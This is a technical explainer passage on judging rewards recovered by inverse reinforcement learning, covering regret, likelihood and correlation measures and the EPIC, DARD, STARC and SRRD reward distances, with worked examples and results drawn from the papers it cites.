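In one test, a simulated animal in a 5×5 grid could choose between a reliable goal and a risky one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The animal was risk-averse and went to the reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. Distributional IRL recovered both goals and the high variance of the risky one, while a Bayesian IRL baseline missed the variance. But the baseline's variance isn't meant to measure how much the reward itself varies, so the result doesn't show that its uncertainty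 estimates were wrong.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 159 recordings of freely moving mice, in which a sensor measured dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards they inferred from movement alone had a correlation of about 0.3 with the dopamine levels. Their result is one random reward compatible with the behaviour, and it depends on the prior, the family of distributions and the dominance criterion they chose. They don't claim that demonstrations determine the true reward.

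## How is a recovered reward judged by the behaviour it produces?

A shaped or rescaled reward can have very different values from the true one and still produce the same behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore recommends comparing behaviour rather than reward values. In a simulated test, where the true reward is known, the experimenter computes the apprentice policy from the recovered reward, then scores that policy with the true reward.

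### Regret and inverse learning error

The usual score is regret, the true reward lost by following the apprentice policy:

$$\text{regret} = V_R(\pi^*) - V_R(\hat\pi).$$

Here $V_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, averaged over the starting states. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $R$, and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the recovered reward $\hat R$. Many papers call the same quantity expected value difference or policy loss. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes it for rewards drawn from the posterior.

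Suppose a method recovers the reward for the robot on three squares correctly, except that it assigns 0.2 to turning back instead of 0. As in the PolicyWalk example, the apprentice then moves back and forth between the start and middle squares forever and earns nothing under the true reward. The best policy earns 0.9 from the start square, so the regret is the full 0.9.

Inverse learning error, which Choi and Kim proposed in 2011, compares the same two policies from every state and adds up the differences:

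$$\text{ILE} = \sum_s \left| V_R^{\pi^*}(s) - V_R^{\hat\pi}(s) \right|.$$

For the shuttling robot, the error is 0.9 from the start plus 1 from the middle, or 1.9. This measure detects bad behaviour in states where the apprentice would never begin a run, which regret can miss. However, it grows with the number of states, so its size is hard to interpret unless you know the environment. In FrozenLake, a 16-square game in which the agent slips on ice, Snoswell and colleagues report an error of 55 for their exact version of maximum-entropy IRL, 634 for Ziebart's 2008 algorithm and 597 for a 2010 revision. The standard game gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then ends, so its 16 state values can't add up to more than 16. The reported errors must be on some other scale, so only the comparison between them is informative.

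Both measures require the true reward, so nobody can compute them for doctors or taxi drivers, whose true reward is unknown. They also require the optimal policy for the recovered reward, which in a large environment means training a reinforcement learning agent. If that training fails, a good reward gets a bad score. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this a false negative. If the recovered reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the regret depends on how the program breaks ties.

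The result also depends on which policy the experimenter scores. Many methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy may imitate the demonstrator well even if the reward is poor. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of one such method, adversarial IRL, in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.19 on average. The policies trained during adversarial IRL did about as well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05. When Gleave and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered rewards alone, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7. Scoring only the policy trained alongside the reward therefore measures imitation, and the reward could still be useless for training new agents.

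### Matching actions and predicting choices

A simpler measure is the share of states in which the apprentice and the optimal policy choose the same action. It doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it still requires the true optimal policy, or at least the demonstrator's. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses it with a warning that wrong actions in critical places can be disastrous. Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway to reach its charger. If the apprentice turns back at the doorway and acts correctly on the other 99 squares, it matches 99% of the actions and never reaches the charger. An apprentice can also disagree with the listed optimal action on many squares and lose nothing, because on an open grid going up and then right is often exactly as good as going right and then up.

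Held-out likelihood asks how well the recovered reward predicts demonstrations that the learner hasn't seen. For $n$ held-out choices, it is usually the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is now the Boltzmann policy for the recovered reward and so gives every action some probability. This needs no true reward, which makes it one of the few measures available for human data. But it tests the reward and the assumed $\beta$ together, and only in the states that the held-out demonstrations visit. Behavioural cloning can do well on it without having a reward at all.

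Likelihood and value-based measures can disagree. In the FrozenLake experiment, Snoswell and colleagues also computed the log-likelihood of the training demonstrations. Their own algorithm did best on both measures, with a log-likelihood of −133. Of the two older algorithms, the 2008 version had the better log-likelihood (−336 against −365) and the worse inverse learning error, although the difference in log-likelihood is within the margin of error.

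Without a true reward, experimenters can also compare predicted behaviour with recorded behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues did this with taxi routes in Porto, training on 13,551 routes and testing on 5,808 others. They measured how much of each real route's length the predicted route covered, and how much the two routes differed in their feature totals (such as distance driven on toll roads or highways). Their algorithm did best on both measures. The most useful comparison was with a program that learns nothing and always takes the shortest route. This program beat the 2008 algorithm by a wide margin, which comparing IRL methods only with each other would not have shown.

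### Comparing the numbers directly

Many papers compare the two rewards directly anyway. If $R_i$ and $\hat R_i$ are the true and recovered rewards for the $i$th of $n$ states or actions, two common measures are

$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (R_i - \hat R_i)^2, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\sum_i R_i \hat R_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \hat R_i^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two lists of rewards after subtracting each list's average. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it uses only the order of the rewards.

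Doubling the recovered reward or adding a constant to it changes the squared error. Doubling doesn't change cosine similarity, neither change affects Pearson correlation, and Spearman correlation stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the rewards. Potential shaping can change all four measures. On the three squares, for example, the true rewards (0, 1, 0) and the shaped rewards (9, −9, −10) have a Pearson correlation of −0.46. A recovered reward can therefore score badly even when it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one, so researchers have built distances that remove the shaping before comparing rewards.

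A good score can also mislead when there is no shaping. Suppose an agent chooses once among three options with true rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, and two methods estimate these rewards differently.

| Measure | Estimate A: (0.9, 1.0, 0.0) | Estimate B: (1.0, 0.0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
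| Regret with all three options | 0.1 | 0 |
| Regret without the first option | 0 | 0.9 |

Estimate A is nearly right about every option but swaps the top two, so the apprentice takes the second and loses 0.1. Estimate B is badly wrong about two of the three options, but the apprentice takes neither of them and loses nothing. An experimenter who measured only regret would therefore prefer B. If the first option is removed, however, an apprentice using A takes the second option, which is now the best, while one using B takes the third and loses 0.9.

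Spearman correlation gives both estimates the same score, because each swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking. Held-out likelihood distinguishes them, but which one scores higher depends on how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always takes the first option, B predicts this slightly better (44% against 40%, with $\beta = 1$). If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, it takes the second option 40% of the time, and its mistakes bring B's average log-likelihood (−1.24) below A's (−1.03).

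Gleave and colleagues make the same point with a similar example. Regret in the training environment measures only whether optimising the reward leads to the right behaviour among those possible there, not how the reward ranks the other behaviours.

### Testing in a second environment

The remedy is to compute regret in a second environment as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) used a grid of coloured dots, where the reward depends on how close a square is to a red or a blue dot. It measured regret in the world where the demonstrations took place, then in a new world with no demonstrations. The paper's method had the lowest regret in both. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, so that an agent that had only memorised its route would run into it.

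A good result in a second environment does not show that the reward will work in others. The result also depends on the chosen normalisation, because rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in the new environment, as Skalse and colleagues proved.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the normalisation as given and study how estimation errors carry over to a new environment. The natural procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it in the new environment, so a small error in the estimate produces a roughly proportional error in the new Q-values. They instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the proportional part of the error left over from imperfectly solving the original environment's equations, though errors from limited data remain.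 Their bounds for the joint method also require the original data to cover the situations that the best policy in the new environment would visit. For example, demonstrations of a car driving on a test track may not cover the situations it would meet on city streets.

### Why can a small reward error mean a large regret?

A short calculation shows when an accurate reward does guarantee good behaviour. Since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat R$, we have $V_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) \geq V_{\hat R}(\pi^*)$, and therefore

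$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \big[V_R(\pi^*) - V_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[V_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - V_R(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the recovered reward undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the apprentice's. If the recovered reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in every state and action, each bracket is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01 everywhere, the value of the apprentice's policy can be at most 0.2 below that of the best policy.

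But experimenters usually report an average error over a set of states, which can be small even when the error is large in rare states. Suppose the recovered reward is exactly right except on one square, where it is 10 instead of 0, and this square makes up one in a thousand recorded steps. The average error over those steps is 0.01. If no other square has a recovered reward above 1, and the apprentice can reach this one in a few steps and wait there, it will go there and stay. Planning leads the apprentice to overestimated states more often than chance would, because it searches for the states where the recovered reward is highest, and overestimated states are more likely to be among them.

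Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, called Mirage. It equals the true reward in their maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On episodes by an expert, who never goes near the spot, the correlation between returns under the two rewards is almost exactly 1. On a mixture of expert and random episodes, the correlation calculated from their figures is still about 0.94. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

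The loss can also be limited by keeping the recovered reward from exceeding the true one. The second bracket then can't be positive, so only errors along the best policy can add to the loss. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves a result of this form. If the two rewards differ little on some near-optimal policy, and the recovered reward is monotone with respect to the true one, planning with the recovered reward loses little true reward. The paper compares the monotonicity condition to pessimism in learning from fixed data. A learner can aim for monotonicity by assigning low rewards to whatever the demonstrations leave out, which protects the apprentice but makes the recovered reward less accurate there.

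Common errors can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that confuse terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want for what follows. Its example has three states. In the first, where the reward is 0, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 and it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the first state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting.

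Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The best policy always moves on and averages 0.19 per step, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the first state. Suppose the recovered reward is correct except that the stepping stone gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. Its Pearson correlation with the true reward is 0.996. But under the recovered reward, always moving on averages 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone averages 1. So the agent stays, and its average under the true reward is −1, the lowest possible.

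This error comes from mixing reward with value, which is the reward the agent can expect to earn from a state onwards. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next. Up to scale, the recovered reward in the example is about 90% true reward and 10% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, every policy that is optimal for the mixture averages −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Unlike potential shaping, the mixture doesn't subtract the added reward when the agent leaves the state.

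Two further theorems describe how such a reward can arise from preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. A person compares pairs of single steps from the same state and counts the value of the state each step leads to, while the learner assumes the person counts only immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learner recovers the value function plus a constant. If the person's values are optimal, the agent in the three-state example then averages −1 for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. This bound is barely more than 1 when $\epsilon$ is small.

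IRL normally avoids this confusion because its model of the demonstrator includes planning. If the model assumed a demonstrator with no foresight ($\gamma = 0$), Q-values would equal rewards, and IRL would make the same mistake of treating every useful step as an end in itself.

Marklund and colleagues say that their first theorem applies only to the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. A 2018 Atari agent trained on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* fits this description. It had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

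### What do recent papers report?

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker revive Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. They gave the method the transition rule and the complete optimal policy for a 16×16 grid where 10% of moves go in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the true one in 94% of the squares.

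That leaves about 15 squares out of 256 where the policies differ. Zhu and colleagues don't report regret for this grid, so the mismatches could be harmless ties or include a doorway. The cosine similarity is also hard to interpret on its own. They say a random reward should score around 0, which is true if rewards are positive as often as negative. But they plot both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If they computed the similarity on that scale, whether 0.85 is a good score depends on how many squares carry a reward.

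*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider set of checks. Their method, LFIRL, first trains a generative model to imitate the demonstrator's actions, then derives Q-values from that model and rewards from the Q-values. They compared it with eight other methods on six simulated tasks, three in mazes and three in object manipulation.

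| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 |

(The table leaves out four methods whose averages fall between the last two rows.) LFIRL's Spearman correlation is higher than its Pearson correlation on every task. In a simulated kitchen, for instance, they are 0.81 and 0.67, so the recovered reward orders the samples better than it reproduces the gaps between them. An agent choosing between a small certain reward and a large uncertain one needs the gaps to be accurate too.

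For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new agents on the recovered rewards, the test that adversarial IRL failed in Gleave and colleagues' maze. They report that LFIRL's agents performed best or close to best in most cases. The new agents ran in the original environments, so this test could miss an error like estimate B's. For the other two tasks, they checked whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones.

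The correlations could reveal such an error, but they also depend on a choice Chen and colleagues made. The generative model gives only the differences between Q-values for actions in the same state, so LFIRL has to add an unknown number for each state before it can compute rewards. Demonstrations don't determine these numbers, so Chen and colleagues choose them by penalising large rewards and requiring a value of zero once a run has ended. A different choice could give a very different correlation, so a score of 0.77 depends partly on how closely their choice matches the way the benchmark's designers wrote the reward.

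## How can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly. It should be zero when the rewards differ only by potential shaping or a positive scale factor, since neither changes the best behaviour. Correlation doesn't meet this requirement, because shaping one reward can change its correlation with the other. The distance should also bound the regret, so that a small distance guarantees that an agent optimising one reward does well under the other.

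Mean squared error fails the first requirement. For the robot on three squares, the true rewards (0, 1, 0) and the shaped rewards (9, −9, −10) lead to the same trip to the goal, but the mean squared error between them is about 94. A reward of −1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else makes the robot avoid the goal forever, but its error is only 1.3.

A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero for two different rewards. It must still be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is useful when evaluating the true reward takes a lot of resources. A benchmark's designers can build a proxy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward once, and any reward that others later compare with the proxy is then at most $\epsilon$ further from the true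 reward than from the proxy.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaped versions of a reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

$S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random variables. The analyst chooses a distribution over states, from which $S$ and $S'$ are drawn independently, and a distribution over actions, from which $A$ is drawn. So $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and moving to a random state.

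Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers both the reward for leaving $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the change. Raising the potential of $s'$ by 1 raises the reward for entering $s'$ by $\gamma$ and lowers $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ by $\gamma$, so these changes also cancel. The last term removes any constant.

The averages need a reward for every pair of squares, including jumps the robot can't make. Suppose the true reward would also pay 1 for a jump from the start straight to the goal, and 0 for all other pairs. With every square equally likely, the canonical forms agree:

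| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 0 | 9 | −0.23 |
| middle to goal | 1 | −9 | 0.47 |
| middle to start | 0 | −10 | −0.23 |

EPIC's second step removes the scale. It computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

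In the earlier example with three options, the agent makes a single choice, so shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and the Pearson step already ignores constants. Estimate A, which swapped two nearly equal options, has a distance of 0.09. Estimate B, which was badly wrong about two of the three, has a distance of 0.82, even though its regret was lower.

### Does a small EPIC distance predict good behaviour?

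Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances. Episode return correlation applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes. The nearest-point method searches the shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward.

In one test, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. One reward gives 1 near the centre, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC measured a distance of less than 0.001 between the two, compared with 0.56 for episode return correlation and 0.58 for the nearest-point method. Episode return correlation gives too large a distance because shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting position, which varied. The nearest-point method relies on an approximate search and took 31 hours to compare all the rewards in this test. EPIC took less than two hours, and a rougher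 version took 17 seconds.

EPIC also distinguishes between rewards that lead to the same behaviour only under some transition dynamics. On a 3×3 grid, two rewards named Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but not if the agent can slip. The best policy for Cliff then takes a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

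The main experiment used the maze in which policies trained on adversarial IRL's rewards had failed. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true one in the original maze, then trained agents on that reward in a version with the wall moved. They tried three coverage distributions, which determine the transitions used for the correlation: one from random actions, one from an expert and one from a mixture of the two.

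| Reward | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
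| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the ones closer to the true reward led to better returns in a maze that was not used to measure the distance. But the distances don't rank the two good rewards correctly. The reward learned from preference comparisons is further from the true reward than the one learned by regression, yet it led to a higher return. Training on the true reward gave a lower return than either, so differences of this size probably come from the training of the agents. With only two good rewards and two bad ones, the experiment shows that EPIC can separate usable rewards from useless ones in this maze, but it provides little evidence about finer comparisons.

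Mirage's distance from the true reward is close to zero on expert data, even though an agent trained on it fails, because the expert almost never goes near the one spot where Mirage is wrong. The error shows up only on data from the mixture, which both gets around the wall and strays from the goal.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits the regret of an agent that follows the best policy for $\hat R$ when the true reward is $R$:

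$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behaviour of the two optimal policies. If one of these policies takes a transition with probability 0.5 at some moment and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 0.01, then $K$ must be at least 50. If the coverage distribution leaves the transition out, no $K$ is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. For Mirage on expert data, $K$ is very large or doesn't exist.

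A uniform distribution over all transitions always gives a finite $K$, which is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers plausible transitions broadly, because giving probability to impossible ones makes $K$ larger than necessary.

Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. If the robot's stay at the goal counts as a fourth kind of step and all four are equally likely, $K$ is at least 4 and the bound is at least 320 times the distance. Returns from the start range from 0 to 0.9, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.003. None of the learned rewards in the maze had a distance close to that small, so the case for using EPIC at ordinary distances is empirical.

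### DARD: average over steps that can happen

EPIC averages rewards over transitions between arbitrary states, most of which are absent from the data used to train a learned reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training example resembles this, so the learned reward for it is essentially arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that reward in its averages.

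Suppose a learned reward for the three squares is right about every step the robot can take but assigns 10 instead of 1 to the impossible jump from start to goal. The robot still behaves perfectly. But EPIC's averages include the wrong value, so the EPIC distance from the true reward, measured over the robot's three steps, is 0.64.

DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a model of the environment to choose the states in the averages:

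$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one that it can reach from $s'$. Shaping still cancels out, and the second stage is the same Pearson distance. The last term is still a weak point because it needs rewards for transitions from $S'$ to $S''$ that may be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues argue that the two states are at least close together.

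They tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm moves to a target. They trained reward networks on reward labels and on preference comparisons, then trained agents on those rewards. These are the distances from the true reward with coverage from random actions:

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Average true return |
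|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places both rewards almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although both led to higher returns than the true reward did (9.6). In Reacher, it ranks the two in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly in both tasks, but its distances in Reacher differ by only 0.01, even though one agent scored less than half as much as the other.

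Another comparison shows that impossible transitions cause EPIC's problem. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the Bouncing Balls regression network on random pairs of states, which gave it data on the jumps EPIC uses, the EPIC distance fell from 0.69 to 0.01. However, they had given the networks in this task input features they expected to cause trouble on impossible transitions. Each task also provides only one pair of ordinary learned rewards to rank.

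DARD needs a transition model, but a model that Wulfe and colleagues learned from data worked nearly as well as the true one. DARD also does badly when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as with a reward for being close to a target. Nearby transitions then have almost the same reward, so noise in the learned reward dominates the comparison.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances (the name stands for standardised reward comparison). Each member has three steps:

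1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

Their main canonical form, value-adjusted levelling (VAL), starts from any fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random:

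$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$. The formula gives the advantage of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the beginning.

For a robot that moves at random on the three squares, the middle is worth 0.84 and the start 0.76. The canonical rewards are 0 for moving from start to middle, 0.16 for going on to the goal and −0.16 for turning back. The shaped reward gives the same three numbers. The faulty jump has no effect either, because the formula averages only over transitions that can happen, so the distance is zero, as it should be. DARD doesn't manage this. If the robot counts as staying at the goal once it arrives, DARD's last term includes the jump from start to goal, and the distance is 0.86, even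 worse than EPIC's. (In a larger world, a jump across the whole map wouldn't appear in that term.)

Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds for every distance in the family. Take any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ such that $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then loses a limited amount of true reward:

$$V_R(\pi_1) - V_R(\pi_2) \;\leq\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi V_R(\pi) - \min_\pi V_R(\pi)\Big)\, d(R,\hat R).$$

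The constant $U$ is the same for all pairs of rewards in a given environment. The lower bound is that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least $L$ times the same expression, where $L$ is another positive constant. So a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means a large loss is possible. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

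EPIC has neither guarantee. Its regret bound grows with the size of the reward, $\|R\|_2$, which can be very large even when the agent's choices hardly affect its return. Suppose a robot turns left or right at every step and then slides at random onto dry ground or ice. Two reward functions both give 100 for dry ground and −100 for ice, but one adds 1 for turning left and the other adds 1 for turning right. The best policy under each is the worst under the other, yet the EPIC distance is only 0.005, because the two functions share the large terms that the robot can't influence. VAL averages these terms out first, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards.

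EPIC has no lower bound either, since it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. In the earlier ice example, suppose one reward function gives 1 for either outcome and another gives 2 for dry ground and 0 for ice. They have the same average, but EPIC treats them as different. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD also lacks a lower bound in some environments, and nobody had proved an upper bound for it.

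Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that no substantial improvement is possible. The constants can still matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues tested how closely 223 measures tracked regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions.

| Canonical form | Size and distance measured by | Correlation with regret |
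|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Root of summed squares | 0.778 |
| DARD | Root of summed squares | 0.782 |
| VAL | Root of summed squares | 0.856 |
| VAL | Summed absolute values | 0.873 |

The VAL canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance measures. The choice of measures can matter more than the choice of canonical form. With measures based on the largest single entry, the correlation for EPIC's form fell to 0.052.

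In these environments, both the outcomes of actions and the rewards were random, so many of the rewards EPIC had to compare differed only in how they divided the same average among outcomes. The gap might be smaller in a nearly deterministic maze, and the experiment provides little evidence about learned rewards.

Skalse and colleagues also tried VAL in Reacher, where they had to estimate everything from samples. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, out of a maximum of 2. Sampling noise inflates the distances because the calculation adds up absolute differences. The rewards are still in the right order, as Skalse and colleagues emphasise, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would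 probably reject a good reward.

### Should the distance depend on the environment?

Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions in EPIC because a transition that can't happen in training may become possible in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues accept that this makes EPIC robust to arbitrary changes in the environment. Their own distance assumes that the transition rule stays roughly the same. They tested it only by training agents in the same environment where they measured the distances.

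A distance tied to one environment can miss differences that appear in another. In the ice example, a STARC distance for the original environment is zero between the two rewards, although they disagree once the action always lands on ice. EPIC would have distinguished them before the environment changed.

Skalse and colleagues reply that an analyst who plans to use the reward elsewhere can compute the distance with the new environment's transition rule. This is the better option if someone knows that rule or can draw samples from it. Otherwise, EPIC is safer, provided the reward functions give meaningful values for unfamiliar transitions. A short weighted sum of well-understood features may do so, but a neural network trained on one robot's movements probably doesn't, in which case EPIC would be comparing unreliable values.

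### When most transitions are missing from the data

The averages in EPIC and DARD also assume a reward is available for every transition they use, but recorded data often lacks some of them. For example, a 10×10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time uses fewer than 400 of them.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect on EPIC in an 8-state world where every step has a true reward of 1. They shaped this reward at random 1,000 times and computed the canonical form of one step each time. All the results should be equal.

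| Share of transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| About 33% | 2.84 |
| About 77% | 7.36 |

The error arises because the usual way of computing EPIC from samples adds up the rewards present in the sample but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. The resulting averages are too small to cancel the shaping.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over states that follow one another in the data:

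$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {} & R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s, S_2) + \gamma\big[\bar R(s', S_1) - \bar R(S_3, S_4)\big] \\ & + \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3, S_6) - \bar R(S_2, S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1, S_5) - \bar R(S_4, S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the reward for moving from $X$ to $Y$, averaged over actions and over the states in each group. $S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ the non-terminal states that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains every state where a recorded transition starts, and $S_4$ every state where one ends. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively.

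The first line resembles EPIC, except that its random states come from different groups. The groups' average potentials differ, so some shaping remains, and the four terms on the second line cancel it. Two of these terms, $\bar R(S_3,S_6)$ and $\bar R(S_4,S_5)$, may require unrecorded transitions, but because the groups overlap, at least some of the necessary data should exist. SRRD then uses the Pearson distance, as EPIC and DARD do.

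Nyanhongo and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds the shaping that remains when data are missing, relative to the size of the canonical reward. The upper bounds are $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ is the largest unshaped reward.

The ranking is less informative than it looks, because SRRD's limit is lower as a result of its longer formula. In the worst case, the proof limits the leftover shaping to $2M$ for all three methods, then divides by $Z$ times the number of terms that remain in each formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. The proof also assumes that almost no transitions are missing from the averages that follow the order of the data, which make up most of SRRD's formula. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not rank this way in practice.

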